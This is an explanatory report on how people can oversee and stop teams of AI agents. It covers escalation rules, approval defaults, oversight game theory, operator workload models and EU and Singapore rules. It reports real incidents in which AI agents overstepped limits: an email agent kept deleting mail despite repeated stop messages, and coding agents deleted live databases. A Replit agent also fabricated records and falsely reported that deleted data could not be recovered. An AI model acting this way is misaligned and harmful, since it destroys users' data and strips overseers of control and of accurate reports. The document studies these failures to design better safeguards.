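In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an agent sort her email using OpenClaw, open-source software that runs on the user's own computer and can operate their accounts. Yue says she told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to (post quoted in Willison, 2026). This method had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). But her real inbox was so large that the software shortened the earlier conversation to save space, a process called compaction. The agent lost her instruction and began deleting emails.

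Yue's screenshot shows that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent continued to issue commands. She had to run to the computer and end the program there. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

Yue's original instruction and her stop messages were all text, so they could work only if the agent retained them and acted on them. A standing limit on the agent's access doesn't depend on either. The agent only needed to read the emails to suggest which ones to delete, and with read-only access it couldn't have deleted any, whatever it forgot. In its advice on OpenClaw, IMDA likewise recommends enforcing human approval through the system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its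 prompt. Testing had also given Yue false confidence, because the test inbox was too small to trigger the failure.

*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) retells a similar case reported by Fortune. An investor building software with a Replit agent wrote his key restrictions in capital letters. The agent did well enough for eight days, then deleted 1,206 records about executives and made up 4,000 user records. It also wrongly told him that he couldn't recover the deleted data. This is another reason to check an agent's reports against the system itself.

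These are anecdotes about single agents, so they don't establish how often agents ignore instructions. But they show that a company relying on instructions alone has no protection when an agent ignores one.

Standing limits, such as the floor of 12 servers, also have a weakness, because they help only if somebody has foreseen the bad outcome. Huang argues that a person may approve 47 operations one by one and still not have authorised the outcome they produce together. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose writing one specification for a whole team of agents that sets which tools and data they may use and how they may interact. Separate software enforces it, so the limits don't depend on the agents complying. Such a specification could reduce indirect conflict through a rule that involves two agents, such as one that lets the security agent restart servers only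 while at least 14 are running. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of selected parts, which shows that the mechanism can run but not how many harmful combinations a company would think to prohibit.

### Half-finished work

Even a stop that works can do damage. Suppose the cost agent is replacing two of the 14 servers with cheaper ones:

1. It stops sending customers to the two old servers.
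2. It shuts them down.
3. It starts two cheaper servers.
4. It sends customers to the new servers.

If the operator stops the cost agent after step 2, the service has 12 servers instead of 14. Normally the reliability agent would start two more, but it can't if the operator has also frozen the server count. If the cost agent held a lease when it stopped, other agents may have to wait for the lease to expire before they can finish the job.

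The company can reduce this risk by having the agent start the new servers before it shuts down the old ones. An interruption then leaves the service with too many servers instead of too few, and two extra servers cost about $4 an hour. The company can also define safe stopping points, so that a paused agent completes the replacement before it stops. But when every further step does harm, as in Yue's inbox, the operator needs an immediate stop, so the controls should offer both kinds.

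### Undoing changes and repairing harm

The operator can restore the server count in minutes. Changing the log-storage setting back to twelve months is just as easy, but it doesn't recover the entries the cost agent has already deleted. IMDA notes that a change may also be hard to reverse if it creates obligations, as a contract or sale does.

A company can make some deletions reversible by delaying them. PocketOS, which provides software for car rental companies, lost its live database in April 2026. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, a coding agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, normally a separate copy of the system for testing. It misused a credential with full rights and deleted the live database with a single command. Tom's Hardware reports that the cloud provider's system then wiped the backups too. The whole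 deletion took nine seconds, too fast for anyone to notice and send a stop message. A credential that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the deletion.

The provider, Railway, later recovered the data and, according to Tom's Hardware, extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. A delay like this uses some storage but gives people time to notice a mistake. It wouldn't have saved the logs in the cloud service, because weeks passed before the company needed them. The delay has to be longer than the time it usually takes to discover the harm, and that time is hard to estimate when a conflict is hidden.

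Undoing one agent's change can erase another agent's work. Suppose the cost agent shortens how long logs are kept on Monday, and the security agent corrects a different setting in the same file on Tuesday. If the operator restores Sunday's version of the file, both changes disappear. Reversing only the log setting would keep the security agent's correction. But if the cost agent still has access and the same objective, it may shorten the storage period again the next night.

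Some harm remains even after an action is fully reversed. Restoring the servers won't bring back customers who left while the service was slow. The company may also have to offer refunds or warn people whose data was exposed in an intrusion. An operator usually needs someone else's approval to promise either.

### Who may overrule whom

If the operator in the cloud service works for the operations department, finance could reasonably object to that person raising the spending ceiling for a sale, even if the controls allow it. Giving the decision to a managing agent doesn't avoid the problem. IMDA advises that people shouldn't grant an agent permissions beyond their own, so an operator without the authority to overrule finance shouldn't authorise an agent to do it.

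| Arrangement | Who decides about the servers | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named owner per workflow | Finance for the cost agent, operations for the reliability agent | Every agent has someone who can stop it | Neither owner can settle a dispute between the two |
| Joint owner of the shared resource | One person authorised by both departments | Repeated disputes get a consistent answer | The departments have to know what they share |
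| Appeal to a senior manager | A manager responsible for both departments | The decision binds both sides | It is slow, and the manager may know little about servers |

ITPro recommends a named owner for every important AI workflow, with the authority to change or suspend it. This works well when an agent malfunctions, because everyone knows whom to call. It works less well when two agents conflict because each is doing what its department asked, since either owner acting alone can only give way to the other.

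A joint owner is better for direct conflicts that recur, because the departments can identify the contested resource in advance. For an indirect conflict, the departments would have to appoint an owner for the shared outcome, such as response time, with authority over both restarts and the number of servers. For a hidden conflict, they wouldn't know what to make the owner responsible for. A committee with one member from each department can also deadlock, so either one person should decide or the committee needs a way to break ties.

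Appealing to a senior manager suits rare and expensive disputes, but probably not ones that come up in the middle of the night. If the agents belong to different companies, there may be no common manager, so the companies would have to agree on a procedure in their contract.

These arrangements work best together if the company separates the authority to pause the agents' actions from the authority to resolve the conflict. The operator could freeze the server count or suspend the deletion of logs until the next working day, but could not decide the trade-off permanently. The joint owner would make that decision, and the senior manager would step in if the departments still disagreed after a fixed period. The company should put this in writing so that the operator doesn't hesitate to intervene and isn't blamed for someone else's decision.

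A temporary hold still favours one side, so the operator should choose the option that is easier to reverse. Holding the service at option A instead of B for eight hours costs $100. Keeping the extra eleven months of logs costs about $30 a day, whereas deleting them is permanent. Holds also need a deadline, because the department that benefits has no reason to settle the dispute quickly.

The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. IMDA suggests denying an agent's action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. That default is sensible for deleting logs, but it could do harm if the reliability agent needs approval to add servers during a surge. A separate default for each kind of action would be safer.

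### What law and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, adds that Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

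Lawmakers have postponed these duties. An online edition of *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive areas of use, and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers regulated products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The agents in the cloud service would probably fall outside these duties unless the company used them in one of the areas listed in Annex III, such as education.

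Article 14 refers to "the high-risk AI system" and contains no rule for several agents acting together, so it is unclear whether three agents on one service count as one system or three. If they count as three, each could halt safely on its own and still leave the service short of servers. If they count as one, somebody would have to define a safe state for the whole team, even when the agents come from different suppliers. The article also doesn't specify whose decision prevails when two overseers disagree. It requires two people to confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, but this requirement checks accuracy and doesn't settle disputes between departments.

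Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Huang criticises it for not specifying whether people must oversee individual operations or their combined outcome.

Singapore's framework addresses agents directly, but it is guidance for organisations, not law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and IMDA published a revised version in May and updated it in June. The revised version lists conflict between agents as a risk, using the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to resolve complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as separately, limiting the memory they share, and halting them after serious alerts until a person reviews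 the case.

The framework also makes senior leaders responsible for setting agents' limits and the escalation process, but it doesn't specify who should resolve conflicts between two departments' agents. Even if the company in the refund example gave both agents separate identities, narrow access and spending limits, the customer would still be waiting for a refund that one agent had offered and the other had blocked.

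## Which conflicts need a human decision?

The support agent and the revenue agent could settle the stalled refund themselves, for instance by offering the customer half the money. A managing agent could instead apply a company rule, such as allowing any refund below $50, or a person could decide. A company would gain little from using agents if a person had to decide every dispute, but without any human decisions it would discover some bad settlements only after they had done harm. Five criteria help a company choose among these options.

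| Criterion | The agents settle it | A managing agent applies a rule | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule cover the case? | Yes, and both agents read it the same way | Yes, but the agents disagree about how it applies | No, or two rules conflict |
| How large is the possible loss? | Small | Moderate | Large |
| Can the company undo the choice? | Yes, within minutes | Yes, at a known cost | No, or only in part |
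| Do the principals disagree? | No | About this case, but they have agreed on the rule | About the rule itself |
| Does the choice affect an absent party? | No | Yes, but the rule takes that party into account | Yes, and no rule takes that party into account |

Few conflicts fall entirely into one column. The nightly dispute over the number of servers belongs mostly in the middle one. The company can set a trade-off rule and can reverse a bad choice within minutes, but the two agents will keep undoing each other's changes unless something applies the rule. The dispute over a $30 refund also belongs there. The customer is an absent party, since the support agent acts for the support department, but a sensible refund policy already takes customers into account. The dispute over security logs belongs in the right-hand column on almost every row.

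When the rows point to different columns, agents can settle a conflict without a rule if the possible loss is small and reversible. For example, if no rule determines which of two test servers should restart first, the agents can pick either. Disagreement between principals and harm to an absent party are harder to outweigh. In some truces in Anthropic's migration experiment, agents gave up a user's instructions without that user's consent, and an absent party can't object to a settlement it never hears about. Unless the possible loss is trivial, a person should decide when the principals disagree about the rule or when the rule ignores someone the choice affects.

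### A test for asking

A short calculation can show whether the stakes justify an interruption. Let $p$ be the chance that the agents' choice is wrong, $q$ the chance that a person would correct a wrong choice, $L$ the loss from a wrong choice, and $c$ the cost of interrupting the person and waiting for an answer. If the agents don't ask, the expected loss is $pL$. If they ask, the company pays $c$, and a wrong choice survives only when the person fails to correct it. Asking is therefore cheaper when

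$$c + p(1-q)L < pL, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p \times q \times L > c$$

Suppose the agents' choice has a 5% chance of being wrong, a person would correct 80% of wrong choices, and an interruption costs $30. If a wrong choice would lose $2,000, the agents should ask, because asking prevents an expected loss of $80 (0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000). If it would lose $200, asking prevents an expected loss of only $8, so the agents should go ahead. The break-even loss is $750.

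Delay can make it too expensive to ask a person. If a crowd of customers arrives and each minute of waiting costs $20, a ten-minute wait adds $200 to the cost of asking, and even the $2,000 loss no longer justifies it. People have to set a rule in advance for conflicts that arise at such times.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive a special case of this test, in which the person always corrects a mistake. An agent should then escalate when its chance of being right is below $1 - c/L$. For the $2,000 loss, the agent would have to be at least 98.5% sure before acting alone.

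The test also assumes that the person never replaces a good choice with a bad one, which is reasonable if the person reviews the agents' choice and overrules it only for a clear reason. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) instead considers a junior agent that hands its task to a senior one, which may also fail. If a busy manager decided the $2,000 case from scratch and was right 80% of the time, the expected cost of asking would be $30 plus 20% of $2,000, or $430. Leaving the case to agents that are right 95% of the time would have an expected cost of $100. Whether to ask can therefore depend on whether the person would check the agents' choice or decide from scratch.

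### Where the test fails

Agents are poor at estimating their own chance of error. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest had cancelled a hotel booking or a lender had approved a loan. Each model made a prediction, then either acted on it or escalated. The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by comparing how often it escalated with and without information about accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%.

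The models also differed in how much confidence they required. GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time when its information was 53% accurate, while the smaller GPT-5-nano still did so at 91%. Two agents on one team could therefore escalate very different shares of their disputes to people, even if the same developer made both models.

Telling the model the penalties for wrong actions and for escalating helped mainly when it also reasoned at length. When the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Telling it the penalties raised this only to 64%, but also letting it reason raised it to 79%. With further training in how to calculate expected penalties, the model made almost no mistakes. However, this calculation relied on an accuracy figure that the researchers supplied, and in a real dispute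 there may be nobody to supply one. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%.

*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) offers a possible remedy from content moderation. A separate model estimates whether the AI's answer is right, and a rule based on the cost of errors and of human review then decides whether to trust the answer. An organisation could train such a model on past disputes if it knew which settlements had turned out badly. It might have enough cases about refunds but not about security logs.

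Better estimates wouldn't help when the principals disagree about what counts as an error. Finance may consider a shorter storage period correct, while security considers it a mistake. The agents can't estimate the chance of a wrong choice until someone with authority over both departments decides what counts as right. The test also leaves out any loss the agents don't measure, including most losses to absent parties.

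Many small losses can also share one cause. Suppose the cost agent moves 100 customers' files to slower storage, assuming that none of them needs the files quickly. If the assumption is wrong, each customer will claim a $200 refund. Asking a human about a single customer's files is worth only $8, less than the $30 the question costs. But the assumption is right or wrong for all the customers at once, so one question covers the full $20,000 in possible refunds, and asking it is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $20,000, or $800.

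If the 100 choices could go wrong independently, the total expected saving would still be $800, but the company would have to ask 100 questions to get it, which would cost $3,000. Agents should therefore apply the test to the assumption behind a group of actions. A program could help by adding up the possible losses from all actions that rest on the same assumption.

### How early to ask

The test treats the loss as fixed, but the loss from an undetected mistake grows as agents build on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled this for a single agent on a long task. They first watched eight people use existing agents. When the final result was wrong, these people usually searched the agent's history from the beginning, corrected the first error and waited while the agent redid everything after it.

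The researchers' program compares possible schedules of checks by the time each is likely to take. For each interval between checks, it adds together:

1. the time the user needs to check the result;
2. the expected time for the rest of the task if every step so far is right;
3. the expected time to find the first error, redo the work from there and finish the task, weighted by how likely the error is to occur at each step.

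The program then works backwards from the last step to find the fastest schedule. Frequent checks waste time when errors are rare, but long intervals between checks leave more work to search and redo when an error occurs. With 90% accuracy per step, the chance of completing ten steps without an error is about 35%.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. With intermediate checks, participants finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks. These checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. The comparison appears to include only runs with an error, so it probably overstates the time saved with an agent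 that often makes none.

The study suggests that agents should ask a human as soon as they find that their objectives are incompatible. Asking at the start of the migration experiment would have put hardly any work at risk, whereas the tournament came after the agents had written three versions of the backend.

The schedule is less useful for deciding whether a conflict needs a person. It assumes that each step is clearly right or wrong and counts only lost time, so permanently deleting a file could seem minor. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should consider other losses and require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. Agents that share a budget or a codebase should therefore ask a person before making an irreversible change, even if they estimate that the risk is low.

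### How well managing agents judge

A managing agent could make many decisions for people if it applied the company's rules well. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 simulated projects, including a contract negotiation and a product recall. Each project had AI workers, simulated human workers, and a simulated client whose priorities could change mid-project. The paper compared three managing agents, all based on GPT-5, and ran each five times per project. One reasoned step by step about its next action, another assigned every task at the start, and the third had to take actions chosen at random.

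| Managing agent | Goals achieved (0 to 1) | Constraints respected (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| All tasks assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

None of the three agents did best on all four measures, which were goals, constraints, client engagement and time. The agent that assigned everything at once achieved the most goals and was much faster than the step-by-step agent in 16 of the 20 projects. But it followed fewer constraints than the step-by-step agent and engaged less with the client. The step-by-step agent took 46.9 simulated hours on average, partly because tasks had to wait for people.

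Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can do harm. For an organisation with conflicting objectives, the difference in how many constraints the managing agents broke may matter more. A limit such as "keep the logs" often protects a department that gains nothing from finishing a project sooner. A company that judged managing agents by completed work alone would choose the one that broke more of these limits.

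The managing agents were simple, and language models graded much of the work, so the scores don't set an upper limit on what newer systems can do. Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the step-by-step agent improved goal achievement but made little difference to constraints, client engagement or the client's preferences, so a better model may finish more tasks without being better at settling conflicts between objectives.

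Giving a managing agent more power doesn't necessarily help either. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two kinds of five-agent team, each of which wrote one business report about each of 43 laptops. In one kind, the manager could order up to two revisions, and in the other it could only comment. The teams whose manager could order revisions used 51.5% more tokens (the units of text a model processes), and a panel of AI judges rated their reports slightly less useful, at 4.62 out of 5 compared with 4.72. Before any revision, the two kinds of team wrote equally good reports. The revised reports contained more words such as "may" and "could".

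Agachan and colleagues argue that a manager's authority improves quality when the manager can verify the work and lowers it when the manager can't. Their evidence for the improvement is weaker than their evidence for the decline. Teams with the more powerful manager and teams with the less powerful one both scored near the maximum on the technical details that a program could check, which left little room for improvement. The more powerful manager also read everything the team had written, while the other read only the latest contribution, so authority wasn't the only difference between them.

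Managing agents may also favour compromise for its own sake. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), five leading models had to reallocate a company's resources after hearing from four advisers who disagreed. The models could generally produce plans that met the constraints, but the more deeply they engaged with the conflicting views, the more moderate their decisions were. As with bargaining between agents, the middle option may not be best for the company.

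A managing agent also has to know about a conflict before it can settle or escalate it. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) examined contradictions between source documents, which are simpler than conflicts between objectives. With all three models tested, more contradictions got lost when the lead agent had to delegate the reading to other agents. Most of the loss occurred after the team had read the documents but before the evidence reached the lead agent. Likewise, a managing agent told only that the other agents have agreed would see no conflict to escalate.

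Some managing agents also control other agents' access. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores these managers by multiplying the correctness of the work by a factor that includes whether each worker received only the access it needed. An organisation could use a similar score to avoid managers that complete work by granting unnecessary permissions.

### A supervising agent in a shop

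In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and lost money by giving staff discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Claudius needed its approval for financial decisions.

The supervisor corrected some of Claudius's decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items fell by half. The supervisor also refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both gave up all the revenue from a sale. The shop began to make money, but Anthropic suspects this happened in spite of the supervisor. The shop also got newer models, better tools and revised instructions in the same period, so the sales figures don't isolate the supervisor's effect.

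Some customers presumably deserved leniency, so the approvals don't show how often the supervisor missed a mistake. A proposed onion deal is clearer evidence that it missed some. An engineer asked the shop to fix a price for onions that it would deliver in January. Neither agent objected, and Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds of onions. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

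Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. A second agent like this may cost almost nothing to consult, but it is least likely to correct the mistakes the first agent can't recognise. The $p \times q \times L$ test wouldn't have sent the onion deal to a person either, because the agents saw no sign that they might be wrong. A fixed rule that a person must approve every new type of contract would have sent it to one.

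Written procedures helped more than the supervisor. Anthropic instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, which made the offers more realistic. A managing agent may therefore be more useful if it checks specific facts than if it gives or refuses approval based on general impressions.

### When the agent chooses whether to ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, use game theory to study when a person can safely let an agent decide whether to ask. At each step, the agent proposes an action and either goes ahead ("play") or asks. At the same time, the person chooses to trust the agent or oversee it. These choices determine what happens:

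| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can approve, replace or stop it |

In Overman and Bayati's game, the person can't intervene unless the agent asks. They designed it this way to isolate the agent's incentive to ask. An organisation that can withdraw an agent's access has more control than the person in the game.

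Their main result is that, under two assumptions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the person worse off. The first assumption is that the game is a "Markov potential game". This means that a single shared quantity, written $\Phi$, rises or falls by exactly as much as a player's own expected reward whenever that player alone changes strategy. The rewards of the agent and the person can then be written as

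$$V_{\text{agent}} = \Phi + U_{\text{agent}} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{person}} = \Phi + U_{\text{person}}$$

where $U_{\text{agent}}$ depends only on the person's strategy and $U_{\text{person}}$ only on the agent's. If the agent switches from asking to acting, $U_{\text{agent}}$ stays the same, so any gain must come from $\Phi$. The person receives the same gain. The second assumption, called "ask-burden", is that the switch doesn't lower $U_{\text{person}}$. Together, these imply that the person's total can't fall. The ask-burden assumption could fail if, for example, a manager learned something valuable from each question.

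The easiest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the person the same reward. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward that subtracts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. The main result is then almost true by definition, because whatever benefits the agent also benefits the person. It is hard to write a reward that reflects what the person wants, including a complete list of unsafe actions, and such a list would miss a hidden conflict.

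Small differences between the rewards can also add up. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ (kappa) per step, the person can lose up to $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ (gamma) measures how much future rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is 400 times $\kappa$.

The game has only one person, which is its most important limitation for a team of agents with conflicting objectives. If the cost agent and the head of finance shared a reward, so that the agent's independence never harmed finance, the result still wouldn't apply to the head of security, who isn't a player. Overman and Bayati think the approach could extend to more agents and people, but they leave this to future work.

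In the main experiment, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the two roles on 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. In test tasks, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that a model can learn to ask selectively when the rewards are clear, but not how people would respond, because a language model also played the person. Asking and overseeing also always led to a safe next step, whereas a real manager may approve a bad action.

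In a simpler test on a grid with patches of lava, the overseer could recognise danger but didn't know the best route, and replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. The pair still learned to avoid the lava completely. Likewise, the operator of the cloud service could prevent the deletion of logs without knowing how long the company should keep them.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) extends the game to cases where the agent and the person each know something the other doesn't. When the agent asks, the person can then infer that something is unusual, but only if the question is a credible signal. If the cost agent asked about every change, the person could easily overlook its question about the logs.

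### What an escalation message should contain

Even a well-timed question fails if the person can't tell what to decide. A useful message gives the incompatible objectives, the options, the cost of each, what will happen if nobody answers, and the deadline. In the dispute over logs, the agents could send the following to the heads of finance and security:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Incompatible objectives | Finance wants a lower storage bill. Security wants twelve months of logs so that it can trace old intrusions. |
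| Options | Keep logs for twelve months, six months or one month. |
| Cost of each | Twelve months saves nothing. Six months saves about $490 a month, but security couldn't trace anything older. One month saves $900 a month and leaves only the last month traceable. |
| If nobody answers | The company keeps twelve months of logs, at an extra cost of about $30 a day compared with one month. |
| Deadline | Friday at noon, because the storage contract renews on Monday. |

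Each department's agent should describe what that department would lose, because an agent that gains from a choice is a poor source on what others would lose. The message should also list what is uncertain, such as whether anyone has searched the old logs for intrusions, since one of the two managers may know.

As with a temporary hold, the default that applies if nobody answers should be the option that is easier to reverse. The deadline should depend on when an option will disappear or when waiting will do too much harm, and it has to allow for how long people usually take to answer. A ten-minute deadline in the middle of the night would in effect leave the decision to whoever chose the default.

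Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence for keeping the message short. Participants took 38% less time per check when they had to consider only the most recent steps, and some found long activity logs disorienting. The researchers recommend showing more detail only where it is likely to be worth the user's attention. The participants were looking for errors, so the study doesn't show which message would best help two managers choose between objectives.

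The company should also decide in advance which conflicts always require a message. Luo and Leon-Garcia include human checkpoints in the specification for the whole team of agents. At a checkpoint, the work pauses until a person gives permission or clarifies what the agents should do. If a checkpoint came before any deletion of security logs, the two managers would get the question even if both agents were certain they had found a good compromise.

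## How many agents can one person oversee?

Each escalation takes some of the operator's time, so an operator with too many agents can't answer every escalation. Robotics researchers have studied a similar limit since the early 2000s, hoping that one person could direct many robots at once.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". It depends on how long a robot can work alone before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum (the neglect time), and on how long a person needs to get it working well again (the interaction time):

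$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the operator can attend to four other agents for 5 minutes each, so one person can oversee 20/5 + 1 = 5 agents (the fan-out). But with five agents, the operator is busy for the whole of every 25-minute cycle and has no time for breaks or for resolving conflicts between agents.

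The interaction time also grows as robots are added. The person has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do and turn the plan into instructions. Olsen and Goodrich think that understanding the situation after each switch is probably the main limit on fan-out. Software can choose the next robot, but the person may then take longer to work out why it needs help. The software may also choose badly. If it always picked the robot making the least progress, it would keep picking one with a broken wheel, even if it would be best to abandon that robot. Similarly, in the cloud service, a dispute that only finance and security can settle could stay at the top of the operator's list.

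### Correcting for waiting time

The formula assumes that the operator responds the moment a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

If each agent in the example waited 5 minutes for attention, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3. An agent may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. To measure both kinds of wait, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones in two 30-minute sessions. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed help.

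Including the waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Participants struggled most with software that warned them of busy periods and recommended schedule changes. They spent so long perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but the results suggest that extra advice meant to save an operator's attention can take it up instead.

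Even the corrected formula may overestimate how many robots one person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both do. It also found that fan-out falls as the gap grows between how long a robot can work alone and how long the operator believes it can. Adding machines beyond some number can even reduce the total work done, according to Wickens, Gosakan and colleagues (2013) in *Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*.

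### Why conflict breaks the estimate

Fan-out treats the robots as independent. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach criticised most research on one operator controlling many robots for making this assumption. In *Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots*, Wang, Wang and Lewis (2008) likewise argued that the average attention each robot needs doesn't capture the work of coordinating robots whose actions depend on one another.

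Conflict also makes neglect time misleading. The cost agent in the cloud service could perform well on its own objective for hours while deleting logs the security agent needs. Measured against that objective, its neglect time is long, so it seems to need little supervision.

The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of agents. Five agents form 10 pairs and ten agents form 45. Suppose each agent needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, as in the fan-out example, and each pair has three conflicts in ten hours that need the operator. If each conflict takes 10 minutes to settle, each pair adds an average of 3 minutes of work an hour.

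| Agents | Attending to agents (minutes per hour) | Pairs | Settling conflicts (minutes per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 1 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 36 | 3 | 9 | 45 |
| 4 | 48 | 6 | 18 | 66 |
| 5 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 90 |

The operator can now handle three agents instead of five. Even three may be too many, because several studies cited by Cummings and Mitchell found that operators perform much worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, or 42 minutes an hour.

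The conflict rate in this example is invented, and a real team's rate will depend on what the agents share. Ten agents working on ten separate products may never conflict. Counting only conflicts between pairs can also understate the problem, as when the security agent's restarts and the cost agent's cuts together harm the reliability agent's objective. A company therefore needs to measure how often its own agents conflict. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually runs three or four coding sessions at once and checks on them only when he needs to. When the work touches other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item. This is one person's account on a vendor's website, but it fits the idea that people can oversee fewer agents when the work affects others.

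### How long a conflict waits

Now suppose the operator does nothing but settle conflicts, which take 10 minutes each on average. Six an hour would fill the hour exactly, so five an hour may look manageable. The standard model of a queue gives a different impression. It assumes that:

- conflicts arrive at random, at a steady average rate;
- the time each one takes varies, with many short cases and a few long ones (an exponential distribution);
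- one operator handles them in order of arrival, and every conflict stays in the queue until its turn.

If $T$ is the average handling time and $\rho$ (rho) is the share of the time that the operator is busy, then

$$\text{average wait} = T \times \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

| Conflicts per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes | 0.5 |
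| 4 | 67% | 20 minutes | 1.3 |
| 5 | 83% | 50 minutes | 4.2 |
| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

At five conflicts an hour, the operator still has 10 free minutes in an average hour. But conflicts sometimes arrive close together, and with so little spare time the operator takes hours to clear the backlog. Small changes also have a large effect at this rate. If each conflict took 11 minutes instead of 10, the average wait would rise from 50 minutes to about two hours.

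The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every conflict took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long. If conflicts came in bursts, the waits would be longer. Bursts are plausible because agents built on the same model tend to act alike.

The robot in Olsen and Goodrich's simplest example stops at an obstacle and waits for instructions, so a delay only wastes time. AI agents may keep acting while they wait. If the cost and reliability agents changed the number of servers nine times an hour, they would make seven or eight more changes during a 50-minute wait. Each change would give the operator more to sort out, which would lengthen the handling time and therefore the queue. If the agents disagreed about whether to delete logs, the cost agent could finish deleting the entries before the operator read the question.

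For this reason, what the agents do by default while they wait can matter more than what the operator eventually decides. At five conflicts an hour, an average conflict lasts an hour, including 10 minutes of handling, so the default applies for most of that time. Suppose the company copied the drone software and let an action go ahead unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. In the queue model, about 83% of conflicts would still be waiting when the 30 seconds ran out, so the operator would usually have no chance to object. Even at three conflicts an hour, about 49% would still be waiting. Holding disputed actions by default preserves the operator's chance to object but causes delay.

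### What developers check in practice

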